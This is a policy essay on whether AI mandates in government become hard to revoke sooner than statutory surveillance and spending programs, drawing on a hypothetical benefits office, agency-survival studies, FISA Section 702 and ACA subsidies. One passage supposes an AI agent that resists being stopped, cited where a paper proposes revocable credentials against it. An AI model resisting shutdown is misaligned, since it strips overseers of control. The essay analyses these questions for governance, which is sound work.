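# Whether AI mandates would become irrevocable faster than surveillance and spending programs

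## What it means for an AI mandate to become irrevocable

Governments have begun to give AI systems work that officials used to do, such as checking tax returns, sorting intelligence and assessing benefit claims. An AI mandate is a law, order or contract that authorizes an AI system to perform such a function, and whoever grants that authority may in principle revoke it. Some writers on AI risk argue that governments would soon find revoking it too difficult. The obvious comparison is with statutory programs, which legislatures create and fund. The main examples here are surveillance powers and spending programs, both of which have a reputation for lasting longer than the reasons for them.

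Some claims processing has already started to move to AI. Australia's National Redress Scheme, which compensates survivors of child sexual abuse in institutions, turned to AI after applicants had waited 16 months on average, according to AAP's *Officials turn to AI to speed up sexual assault claims*. Robles (2026) reported in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* that Democrats in Congress worry about staffing at the Department of Veterans Affairs despite that assurance. One of them, Representative Nikki Budzinski, said some employees had seen the claims technology produce incorrect information.

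### One mandate, on day one and after five years

A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 claims a week and employs 500 caseworkers, who can each settle 20. It brings in an AI system that reads each claim, ranks it by urgency and drafts decisions on the simple ones.

Withdrawing the mandate on day one takes little more than an instruction, because the caseworkers are still there and know the rules. The office loses its set-up costs and perhaps a few days while staff re-sort the claims the system has already handled.

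Now suppose that five years have passed and the office has shrunk to 150 caseworkers by not replacing those who retired. Claims that used to take weeks take days. The city's housing department uses the system's urgency score to allocate emergency housing, and a local charity uses it to hand out food vouchers. If the minister then withdraws the mandate, the remaining staff can settle only 3,000 of the 10,000 claims that arrive each week. Even if the office steadily hires and trains another 350 people over one year, about 182,000 claims pile up before it can settle claims as fast as they arrive, and the backlog remains until it has more caseworkers than it did before the mandate. The housing department and the charity also lose a score their procedures rely on, and the benefits office may not know that they used it.

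The minister's legal power is the same on both dates. Formal revocability means that someone holds such a power, and it is usually the easier half of the problem. At common law a principal ends an agent's authority by revoking it, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes building the equivalent into software. Revoking an AI agent's authority would invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of any sub-agents, whether or not the agent cooperated. That would deal with an AI agent that resists being stopped. It would not remove the significant economic loss that termination in a high-stakes setting may itself cause, another obstacle the paper takes from the legal scholar Noam Kolt.

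Courts can also end a mandate. South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting for the country's Social Relief of Distress grant unconstitutional and invalid, and the government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The grant and its digital eligibility checks both date from 2020, so there is no obvious older manual process to go back to. If the ruling stands, officials would probably have to build one.

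A mandate is revocable in practice only if someone has the legal power to end it and ending it would do less harm than keeping it, so that a reasonable holder of that power could use it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make nearly the same distinction between delegation that is reversible in practice and a nominal right to withdraw it. They point out that an organization can keep both legal authority and physical access and still struggle to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They do not regard this as inevitable, since independent fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions all make interruption easier.

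### The revocation condition

In symbols, a mandate is practically revocable while

K > D + F + H

where K is the expected harm of keeping it and the right-hand side is the revocation cost. D is disruption, the work that goes undone or gets done late; in the example, the 182,000 waiting claims. F is the cost of rebuilding the fallback, meaning the people, skills and systems that could do the work without AI. Here that is the recruitment and training of 350 caseworkers. H is the harm to downstream dependents, the people and organizations outside the mandate that rely on its output, like the housing department. The terms interact, because the longer the fallback takes to rebuild, the more disruption accumulates.

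Suppose a faulty update causes the system to wrongly send 1% of claims, or 100 a week, to the back of the queue. On day one, that is ample reason to withdraw the system. In year five, withdrawal would delay 182,000 claims, while the fault would misroute 5,200 over the following year. A minister looking one year ahead would therefore keep the system unless a misrouted claim did at least 35 times the harm of a delayed one. Looking ten years ahead, the ratio drops to about 3.5, because the office has to rebuild only once while the fault recurs every week. Whether a mandate counts as revocable therefore depends partly on how far ahead the person in charge is willing to look.

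K can also change. A system that works properly has a low K, and few people will mind that it would be hard to remove. The danger is that K jumps after the revocation cost has risen. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) models one such jump. To make AI administration checkable, a government sets up stable review criteria and reusable compliance records, which its successor inherits. The model implies that, as AI-mediated procedures spread across more consequential domains, a successor with illiberal aims becomes sharply more likely to find a way to exploit them while formally complying with them. The revocation cost therefore matters even while a system works well, because it is the amount of harm a government would have to tolerate before withdrawal made sense.

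The claim that AI mandates are worse than statutory programs combines two claims: that they become irrevocable faster, and that they do so more diffusely. Either could be true without the other. "Faster" means that less time passes between the grant and the point where D + F + H exceeds K. "More diffusely" means that the losses from withdrawal fall on more parties, who are harder to identify. Nobody keeps a list of everyone who relies on an urgency score, as a pension agency does of its pensioners. This makes the losses harder to estimate and the people who bear them harder to warn or compensate. It could also weaken the mandate's political defense, since scattered dependents who don't know of one another are less likely than pensioners to organize.

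There are few estimates of how long an AI mandate takes to become irrevocable. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes a threshold of human institutional capacity below which rebuilding is still possible but no institution would rationally choose to do it. In the paper's simulations, institutions reach this threshold in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 if they adopt safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. These figures follow from assumed rates of decay in a world after artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most human mental work, so they give little indication of how long a benefits office would take to reach the threshold.

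### Replacing the provider and withdrawing the function

Much of the disagreement over irrevocability comes from confusing provider switches with function withdrawals. In a provider switch, the benefits office would change its AI supplier, which it could still do after five years. The new system would need the office's rules, access to its databases and perhaps some months of running alongside the old one. The office would not have to rehire anybody, and the housing department might not notice the change if the new system produced scores in the same format. In a function withdrawal, the office would stop using AI for the work and return it to people or older software. Only then would it have to pay the full cost of the fallback.

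Switching to another AI system also solves fewer problems. It helps when the price is too high, an update is bad or the government no longer trusts the company, and the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model Claude is an example. It does little about a weakness that rival systems share. Sienicki and Sienicki note that spare capacity protects an essential service only if it is sufficiently independent of the failure in question. A second AI system trained on similar data may not be independent enough.

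Statutory programs can switch providers too. A legislature can move a surveillance power from one agency to another, or change the contractor that pays out a benefit, without ending the program. Repealing a program should therefore be compared with withdrawing AI from a function. Comparing repeal with a switch of AI provider makes AI mandates look easier to revoke than they are. Even the fairer comparison is a little awkward, because an AI mandate often sits inside a statutory program. Repealing a benefit permanently takes money away from claimants, while withdrawing the AI that processes it leaves their entitlement intact but makes them wait.

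### The case for irrevocability

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, gives the starkest account of how reliance on AI becomes irreversible. In this account, AI starts with emails and administrative tasks and goes on to run departments and supply chains. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, everyone needs more AI to keep up. This leads to "irreversible entanglement", in which people have lost the skills to take back command and essential infrastructure cannot be separated from AI without risking collapse. The paper compares this to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm.

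The comparison to electricity fits function withdrawal well but provider switches poorly, since utilities retire power stations and change suppliers without interrupting service. The passage is also a forecast about whole economies, with no timetable. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a government could not remove AI from its armed forces without endangering itself, because a force without AI would be outmatched. That raises D considerably for military mandates. But fear of rivals also protects surveillance programs, so it does not by itself show that AI mandates would become irrevocable sooner.

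*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that does affect speed, called anticipatory disinvestment. Firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, so human capability shrinks before the automation has fully arrived. In the benefits office example, fewer people anywhere would be training as caseworkers, and hiring 350 of them would take much longer than a year. F would start to climb before the mandate was granted. The strength of this effect depends on how fast human skills fade in practice, which is an empirical question.

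Kulveit and colleagues go further in their account of government and question who would revoke a mandate. They argue that states have had to heed their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Competition with other states, cheaper administration and the promise of tighter control all push governments to replace people in those roles with AI. They point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to citizens. Elections and oversight boards would survive but have less and less control over what AI systems did. If this is right, the revocation condition is too optimistic, because it assumes that whoever holds power gives the harm to citizens its proper weight. However, the argument concerns entire states over a long transition, and a claims system in one office could become hard to withdraw without any of these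 changes.

A third line of argument comes from principal–agent theory, the study of what happens when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) that it cannot fully observe. In *Competence versus control*, an older work that does not mention AI, Abbott and co-authors argue that competent intermediaries are hard to control because the benefits they can create, or the trouble they can cause, give them leverage. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) apply this argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The standard theory assumes that the principal can offer terms and walk away. Even if an AI system has no bad intent, a government that has replaced its own experts with it has fewer alternatives if it wants to leave, and sunk costs and outside vendors narrow its choices further.

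Intelligence agencies and large contractors are known to have this kind of leverage. For the argument to show that AI mandates would become irrevocable faster, the gap in competence between government and agent must also open more quickly when the agent is an AI. That seems plausible, because one AI system can take over a task across a whole agency while human staff leave, but the theory does not establish it.

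Wuttke and colleagues also ran a preregistered survey experiment on how the public views dependence on AI. They showed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of tax administration, welfare claims and bail decisions. Each description was randomly assigned to show humans doing the work, AI doing it with clear benefits, or AI with the same benefits plus one stated problem. One of these problems was dependency. In the welfare version, the agency had laid off officials, the remaining staff could barely check the AI's decisions, and a return to human assessment was nearly impossible. On a seven-point scale, perceived loss of control averaged 4.14 with humans in charge and 5.43 in the dependency condition. The share of people above the midpoint rose from 45.4% to 81.6%. The benefits alone raised trust in government by about half a point, but in the dependency condition trust was about half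 a point below the human baseline.

The experiment suggests that voters would object strongly once they understood that AI had created dependence. It cannot show that AI does create dependence, because people read descriptions in which it already had and the staff had already gone.

### The opposing view and the missing comparison

Skeptics reply that AI systems are modular and replaceable in ways that laws are not. A government can buy the same function from several competing companies, test a replacement alongside the old system and let a contract lapse, whereas repealing a statute takes a legislative majority. An AI contract also creates no class of people legally entitled to its continuation. Better AI might even make it easier to return the work to people, for example by documenting how decisions are made and helping to train new staff. Most of this is convincing about switching providers.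 But whether a government can stop using AI for a function depends on whether it has kept people who can do the work, and competition among AI companies gives it no particular reason to keep them.

No published work appears to directly compare how hard AI mandates and statutory programs are to end. Political scientists have measured how long government programs survive, but most AI mandates are too new for that. The closest comparisons are about how to grant authority well. Legislators already struggle to oversee administrative agencies whose experts know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws on the law governing those agencies and recommends similar safeguards for AI, such as stated reasons and public participation.

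*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests that public bodies adopt a sunset clause when they introduce AI systems that make decisions about people, with an evaluation after, say, three years and possible abolition if the results disappoint. This clause guarantees an occasion to use the formal power to end the mandate. In the benefits office, abolition at the three-year review would be realistic only if enough of the 500 caseworkers were still there.

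## How surveillance and spending programs become hard to end

Programs created by statute can also lose their fallback, but that is seldom the main reason they last. The usual explanation is that a program creates supporters, and anyone who wants to end it has to assemble a legislative majority against them. Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the way a program changes politics after enactment. In *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), a standard statement of the idea, Paul Pierson argued that policies hand out resources, which give people a reason and sometimes the means to organize, and that policies also shape what people know about government and expect from it. The groups that defend a program often form after the program begins. AARP, the largest American lobby for older people, was founded in 1958, 23 years after the Social Security Act.

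### From enactment to entrenchment

Suppose a legislature grants 2 million poorer households $600 a year towards heating. The program costs $1.2 billion a year, or $12 for each of 100 million taxpayers. After one winter it has few committed defenders, because hardly anyone has planned around a single payment. After ten winters, some recipients live in homes they could not otherwise afford to heat, fuel companies sell tariffs designed around the allowance, and charities employ people to help with applications. All of these groups would feel the loss at once, and several have organizations that can complain about it, while few taxpayers would campaign to save $12.

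The agency that runs the allowance also adapts, hiring staff, writing software and signing contracts with payment companies. Its officials become the people legislators consult about whether the allowance works. Other agencies may start using its list of recipients to decide who qualifies for their own programs. Pierson pointed out that commitments like these can lock in a policy even when a different one would have been better at the start, because switching now means abandoning everything people have built around the existing one.

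Repeal also has to get past every veto point, or place where someone can block a bill. In the United States these include the committees of both chambers, a majority of the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president, whose veto Congress can override only with two-thirds of each chamber. A program's defenders can block repeal at any one of them. If the House, the Senate and the president each favored repeal half the time, independently of one another, all three would favor it in only one Congress out of eight. In practice their positions are linked because one party sometimes wins all three, but such periods are usually short. Spending programs face a somewhat lower barrier than surveillance powers because a special budget procedure lets the Senate change many of them by simple majority.

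Veto points divide the formal power to end a program, but they do not make ending it more harmful. The beneficiaries and the agency's operations do that by raising the revocation cost, the sum of D, F and H. A legislature can therefore leave a program in place for decades, even though ending it would do little damage, because no coalition ever controls enough of the government at once. An AI mandate can have the opposite problem. One minister may be able to withdraw it in an afternoon, but doing so would cause great damage. If both last 30 years, they do so for different reasons, and only the AI mandate is irrevocable in the practical sense.

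Feedback can also turn people against a program. *When Policies Undo Themselves* (Jacobs and Weaver, 2015) describes policies that weaken their own support, for instance by imposing unexpected losses on groups able to fight back. The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 limited what older Americans would pay for hospital care and funded this with a surtax of up to $800 a year on the better-off among them. Many of those charged already had similar coverage. They protested so fiercely that Congress repealed most of the act in 1989, before several of its benefits had started.

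Timing mattered a good deal there, because payments came due before the benefits arrived. A program is more likely to survive its first years if the benefits come first. AI mandates mostly follow that order, since claims start moving faster within weeks, while the loss of experienced caseworkers takes years to show.

### How long agencies and programs survive

For a long time, the main evidence on how long government agencies last was Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Agencies Immortal?* (1976), which found that only 27 of 421 US agencies had ended. Kaufman looked at agencies that existed in 1923 or in 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) pointed out that this omits every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973, so the sample overrepresents durable agencies.

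Lewis used the federal government's official manual to follow 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended. Lewis gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%. The data cover 6,550 years of agency life, so an agency's average risk of ending was about 3.8% a year. At that rate, roughly a third of agencies would end within ten years.

Many of those terminations were less final than they sound. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it had changed its name, location and functions, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over its remaining functions. Republicans who won Congress in 1994 had promised to abolish three science agencies in the Interior Department. They eliminated the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions,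 but most of the staff and functions of the National Biological Service moved to the US Geological Survey, the third agency on the list, which survived.

The government usually keeps a function and gives it to another organization, so the agency figures are closer to a count of these transfers than of functions the government stopped performing.

Programs make a better comparison than agencies. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell's *After Enactment* (2010) followed 2,059 federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. According to one secondary account of the results, about 1% of programs ended outright in each year of their first decade, and those that survived the decade were less likely to end afterward. At 1% a year, about 90% of programs would reach the age of ten. That rate is about a quarter of the yearly average for agencies, as one would expect if governments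 abolish organizations more readily than activities.

In both studies, partisan change had a lot to do with which programs and agencies ended. Berry and colleagues found that programs were more vulnerable when the party makeup of Congress had shifted away from that of the Congress that enacted them. In Lewis's data, an agency's risk of termination was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created. An agency created while one party controlled both Congress and the White House was about 20% less likely to survive ten years if the other party later controlled both.

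Lewis also found that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, which a president can often undo without Congress. Governments usually set up AI mandates through orders and contracts, so on this evidence the mandates should start out easier to end than statutory programs. If they prove harder to end, the reason must be what governments would lose by revoking them.

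### Why the risk rises before it falls

These averages don't show when a program becomes entrenched. That requires the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then. An older view, associated with Anthony Downs and Theodore Lowi, held that the hazard is highest at an agency's birth and falls steadily as the agency gains supporters. Theories of agency design imply that the hazard starts low, because the coalition that created the agency protects it best at the beginning, and rises as that coalition breaks up.

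Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argued that an agency's risk of being abolished rises at first and then falls. In their model, a politician creates an agency without knowing how well it will perform and learns about it mainly from occasional failures or acts of disobedience. Because abolishing the agency is costly and hard to reverse, the politician waits for more evidence and acts only once the expected losses from keeping it exceed the cost of ending it by a margin equal to the value of waiting. Almost no agency ends immediately, because the politician has had no time to learn about it. The risk then climbs as failures expose the bad agencies, and falls once most of the remaining ones have a decent record. Some never reach the threshold and survive indefinitely.

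Carpenter and Lewis tested this on Lewis's data, excluding two courts and any agencies that were meant to be temporary. Of the remaining 398 agencies, 227, or 57%, had ended. The risk of an agency ending rose with age and then fell, but their estimates of when it peaked vary. The peak is at about five years in a simple plot and between five and 12 in the fitted curves, and they conclude that 12 is the best estimate. In a looser model with a separate estimate for each year, the risk was about the same in years two and five and lower in years nine and ten, but in years 18 and 19 it was about as high as at the early peak. Those late estimates are noisy because few agencies are still in the data at those ages. The evidence that the risk rises at first is stronger than the evidence for when it peaks.

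The later decline could come from selection rather than entrenchment, in which each agency becomes harder to end as it ages. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, the risk of termination can fall even if the cost of termination is fixed, because politicians weed out the bad agencies and the good ones remain. For example, if half of all programs have a 10% chance of ending each year and the other half have a 1% chance, the average risk starts at 5.5%. It drops to 3.5% after ten years and about 2.2% after 20, although no single program has become harder to end.

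A program may last because ending it would be terrible (a high revocation cost) or because keeping it does so little harm (a low K) that nobody has a good reason to end it. Studies that record only when programs start and end cannot fully separate these two explanations.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was large, which is odd if abolishing them saves money. Their explanation is that ending an agency costs money first and saves it later, if at all. The government has to pay severance, placate the people the agency served, and arrange for someone else to do any work the law still requires. When Congress considered eliminating the Department of Energy in 1996, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, testified that this would raise costs in the short term and save little in the long term, because most of the department's programs would have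 to continue.

O'Leary had an obvious interest in saying so, but the statistical result is consistent with the claim. This is slightly worrying for AI mandates. A government that adopts AI because it is short of money may later be unable to afford to rehire the people it replaced.

### A surveillance power that lapsed and kept running

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a good test of how entrenched a surveillance program can become, because Congress recently let it expire. Enacted in 2008, it allowed US intelligence agencies to obtain the calls, emails and other messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a court order for each target. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote a certification setting out the procedures, which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court could approve for up to a year at a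 time. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a government estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

The program produced the kinds of feedback described above, although its beneficiaries were mostly inside the government. Officials say more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Privacy advocates in both parties have fought the program at every renewal because the agencies inevitably collect some Americans' messages along with those of the targets, and the FBI could search that material without a warrant. They have had some success short of ending the program. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for such searches into law, and by the bureau's count the searches dropped from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, though they were lower still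 in 2024.

Congress had given Section 702 an expiry date from the start and set a new one whenever it renewed the power. An expiry date lets opponents end a program by blocking its renewal at any one veto point, without needing a majority in every chamber. In the spring of 2026, some Republicans were holding out for a warrant requirement. The House passed a three-year extension in April, but it stalled in the Senate. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for using his post to attack the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Even Democrats who usually supported the program refused to renew it under him. On June 11 the House rejected a short extension, with 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats voting against it, and Section 702 expired the next day.

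Before the authority expired, supporters said that the intelligence agencies would be flying blind without it, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that roughly 65% of the president's daily security briefing depended on it, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that wants tighter limits on the program, reported that supporters also claimed surveillance would "go dark" on June 12. The center replied that the law plainly allowed surveillance to continue until March 2027. Senator Chuck Grassley accepted that safeguards existed but told News From The States that it was dangerous to assume the program would run seamlessly after it expired.

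The Brennan Center was right that collection could continue after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a legal analysis written for Congress, explains that a transition clause in the 2008 law keeps any order, authorization or directive already issued in force until its own expiry date. The court had reportedly approved a one-year certification in March 2026, three months before the lapse. Communications companies therefore still have to hand over data, and they keep their protection from lawsuits for doing so. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day. When an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008, a company resisted a directive issued under it, and the court held that the directive remained enforceable.

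Once it was clear that collection would continue, the sense of emergency faded. Roll Call found that by mid-July lawmakers had turned to a budget bill and seemed in no hurry to return to surveillance. One Republican congressman called the program "sort of dark" but "not really dark". House and Senate Democrats were still waiting for a director of national intelligence they could trust, and Trump had said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, had told NPR in June that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", although he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could avoid.

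The fight resumed after the November midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the program, wanted Congress to renew it before the new members arrived. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes him predicting "a very different 702" if Congress waited until the first quarter of 2027. Republican Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Demand Progress and 26 other groups opposed this in a letter (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the program, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*,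 2026). As of November 18, negotiators had not settled whether the defense bill would include the renewal. The existing certification lasts until March 17, 2027.

The 18-year-old surveillance program is still running. The lapse removed the statute but left the activity in place for another nine months, so it has provided almost no evidence about D, the disruption that ending the program would cause. It therefore does not prove that a government can end such a program without much harm. A better test would come in March, if Congress had still not acted.

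The legal fallback would also cover far fewer targets than the program does. After the certification expires, the government will generally have to return to the 1978 procedure, as the Congressional Research Service describes, which requires a separate court application for each target and probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. To cover 349,823 targets in a year, officials would have to file about 1,400 applications every working day, and many of the targets probably would not qualify. Six days before the lapse, Grassley and Senator Tom Cotton urged the administration to identify which targets it might lose, look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. Their request suggests that even the program's strongest supporters doubted that a fallback was ready.

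Most opponents of Section 702 want to add a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' communications, not end the program. Senator Ron Wyden says he would like a program that protects both liberty and security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, went further in June and argued that Congress should let the power lapse if it would not add a warrant requirement. History suggests the power would be renewed in some form. The Protect America Act, a temporary version of much the same power, expired in February 2008, and Congress replaced it with Section 702 five months later.

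### Social Security and the enhanced health insurance credits

Even Social Security, the most famous example of an entrenched program, became hard to end only gradually. Congress passed it in 1935, and Alf Landon, the Republican candidate for president, campaigned against it in 1936. Workers started paying the tax in 1937, but monthly benefits began only in 1940, so for the first few years the program had many contributors and hardly any beneficiaries. About 222,000 people were receiving monthly benefits by the end of 1940. Congress kept postponing scheduled increases in the payroll tax throughout the 1940s, and as late as 1949 more older Americans received means-tested assistance than a Social Security pension.

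Social Security's position improved in 1950, when Congress raised benefits by an average of 77% and extended coverage to about 10 million more workers. By then, about 3.5 million people were receiving benefits. The program's next test came in 1953, when Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress for the first time since it began. Some of them wanted to restructure it, but President Eisenhower expanded it instead. He wrote to his brother in 1954 that any party that tried to abolish it would disappear from American politics.

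By 1954, 19 years after Social Security was enacted and 14 years after its first monthly check, people had paid in for much of their working lives and regarded the pension as something they had earned. The program was also expensive to leave. Because today's workers pay for today's pensioners, moving to private savings would force one generation to pay for both its parents' retirement and its own. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) traces how Social Security gave older people more income and a direct stake in government decisions, and how they went from being among the less politically active Americans to the most active.

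The enhanced health insurance tax credits had a much faster start. The Affordable Care Act had subsidized private insurance for people on low and middle incomes since 2014. In March 2021 Congress increased those subsidies and extended them to people with higher incomes for two years. It later continued both changes until the end of 2025. Enrollment in the insurance marketplaces rose from about 12 million in 2021 to about 24 million in 2025, and most enrollees received the credits. Insurers and hospitals had a strong interest in keeping the credits. KFF, a health research organization, estimated that without them the average subsidized enrollee would pay more than twice as much for coverage.

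Large losses for many beneficiaries were not enough to save the enhanced Affordable Care Act premium tax credits. Democrats refused to pass a government funding bill without an extension, which led to a 43-day shutdown in the autumn of 2025. In December, a three-year extension won 51 votes in the Senate to 48, short of the 60 it needed, and the enhanced credits expired on December 31. The House voted 230 to 196 the following week to restore them, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Although a majority in each chamber had voted for the credits, their expiry date meant that keeping them required a new law, which opponents could block.

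The smaller subsidies from 2014 had no expiry date and continued. They had survived a more direct attack in 2017, when Republicans also controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress and tried to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act. The last attempt failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51, only three and a half years after the subsidies began. A few months later Congress did abolish the tax penalty for going without insurance, which was one of the law's least popular parts and had few beneficiaries to defend it.

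The two sets of subsidies went to largely the same people through the same system, but they had different outcomes, mostly because they differed in what would happen if Congress did nothing. AI mandates are often like the enhanced credits in this way, since a contract usually ends unless someone renews it. That should make them easier to end, at least until the agency depends on the system so heavily that renewal becomes a formality.

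### The time it takes

Pierson's *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), a study of Ronald Reagan's and Margaret Thatcher's attempts to cut social spending, has the clearest comparison of a young program with an old one. Britain's earnings-related state pension began in 1978, and Thatcher's government proposed abolishing it in 1985. The government backed down from abolition after meeting resistance, but in 1986 it cut future pensions deeply. Few retirees were drawing much from the scheme yet, and many workers could still switch to private pensions. In 1981, when Social Security was 46 years old, Reagan's administration proposed cutting its early retirement benefits. The Senate rejected the idea 96 to 0.

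Programs evidently become entrenched at different ages, and the age seems to depend on how long people have relied on the benefits. People take decades to come to rely on a pension, but they can come to rely on a subsidy for their monthly insurance bill within a few years. The 2014 insurance subsidies survived a repeal attempt after three and a half years, by a single vote. The British pension was still vulnerable after eight years, and Social Security's opponents mostly gave up only after 15 to 20. An agency's risk of termination peaks somewhere between five and 12 years, though part of the later decline is probably because bad agencies have already been closed.

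A fair benchmark for statutory programs is therefore about ten years, with a range of roughly 4 to 20. This is a judgment based on a handful of cases and some imperfect survival data, and different cases could easily move it by several years. It applies to programs with no expiry date. The enhanced credits and Section 702 both show that a program with powerful defenders can still lose its legal basis if Congress has to act to keep it.

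An AI mandate would have to become irrevocable in clearly less than ten years to beat this benchmark. The hypothetical benefits office reached that point in five, but only because the example assumed that it lost 350 of its 500 caseworkers in that time. Whether real agencies would move that quickly depends first on how fast they are adopting AI.

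## How fast AI is built into public work

The simplest argument that AI mandates would become irrevocable sooner is that software spreads faster than government programs. An agency can give all its staff a chatbot overnight, while starting a new benefit program means hiring officials, setting up offices and enrolling people. Social Security took more than four years to pay its first monthly benefit. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, passed a million users within two months of its launch in December 2025, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*.

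But statutory programs can also start quickly. Medicare began covering about 19 million older Americans in July 1966, 11 months after it became law. In 2020 the US Treasury made more than 80 million pandemic relief payments within about three weeks of Congress approving them. Those payments reached far more people than GenAI.mil has, and the government stopped making them with little difficulty. A program's reach and the speed of its rollout are poor guides to how hard it will be to end.

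### From access to dependence

An agency typically comes to depend on an AI system in five steps. It offers the tool to staff, staff start to use it, managers redesign the work around it, the agency cuts posts or leaves them unfilled, and finally it drops the old procedure.

In the hypothetical benefits office, access to AI and use of it make the mandate almost no harder to revoke, because all 500 caseworkers are still there. Redesigning the work makes it harder to revoke. Suppose the office has replaced its forms and queues with ones built for the AI system, and caseworkers would work at half speed for four weeks while it restored the old ones. About 20,000 claims, two weeks' worth, would have to wait.

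The difficulty of revocation increases most when staff leave, which caused the backlog of 182,000 claims in year five. If the office has also shut down its old software and stopped updating its manual, it may need six months to rebuild them before it can train anyone, and another 182,000 claims would pile up in that time. These last three steps therefore account for most of the difficulty, but a count of users measures only the two earlier steps.

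Agencies sometimes lose staff before AI can do their work. The US federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth in 2025, partly through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting project. Yet *AI in Government*, a piece by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier published that September on Schneier on Security, found few successful examples of automation from DOGE. An agency that loses staff to budget cuts and then buys AI to cope has lost much of its ability to work without AI before the mandate begins. Withdrawing the AI would be just as hard as if AI had replaced those staff.

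### The federal inventory

The best public record of AI in US agencies is an annual inventory compiled by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2025 edition, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses, of which 1,818 were deployed or in pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The 1,818 figure looks too high. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the counts from OMB's file, gives the following breakdown. The last row is the total minus the other rows.

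| Stage | Uses | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 41% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
| None of these | 338 | 9% |

Pilots and deployed uses total 1,480. The figure of 1,818 also includes the 338 entries that fall under none of the four stages.

The inventory has grown quickly, but the growth rate depends on the starting count. MeriTalk reported 757 uses for 2023 and just over 1,700 in the first count for 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 105% growth from that first count to the 2025 total. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69% growth, which implies a 2024 total of roughly 2,130.

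Even 69% overstates the change in actual use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to new reporting requirements rather than a major change in use, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the total grew by about 50%, and some of that growth probably also comes from better reporting.

The number of entries is also a poor measure of how much an agency depends on AI. The Social Security Administration reported only 33 uses, but Brookings found that 17 of them support services to the public and benefits processing. A problem with one of those 17 could affect far more people than the loss of most of NASA's research projects. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents and writing code, and exempts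 the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. OMB does not ask how many people did the work before the AI system, or whether those people could still do it.

This makes the inventory weak evidence for the claim in the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, an opinion piece that cites the same totals. If anything, the number of retired uses is evidence against that claim. OMB counts a use as retired if an agency reported it the year before and has since discontinued it. The 314 retired uses were about 15% of the roughly 2,130 reported for 2024, compared with yearly rates of about 1% for young federal programs and 3.8% for agencies.

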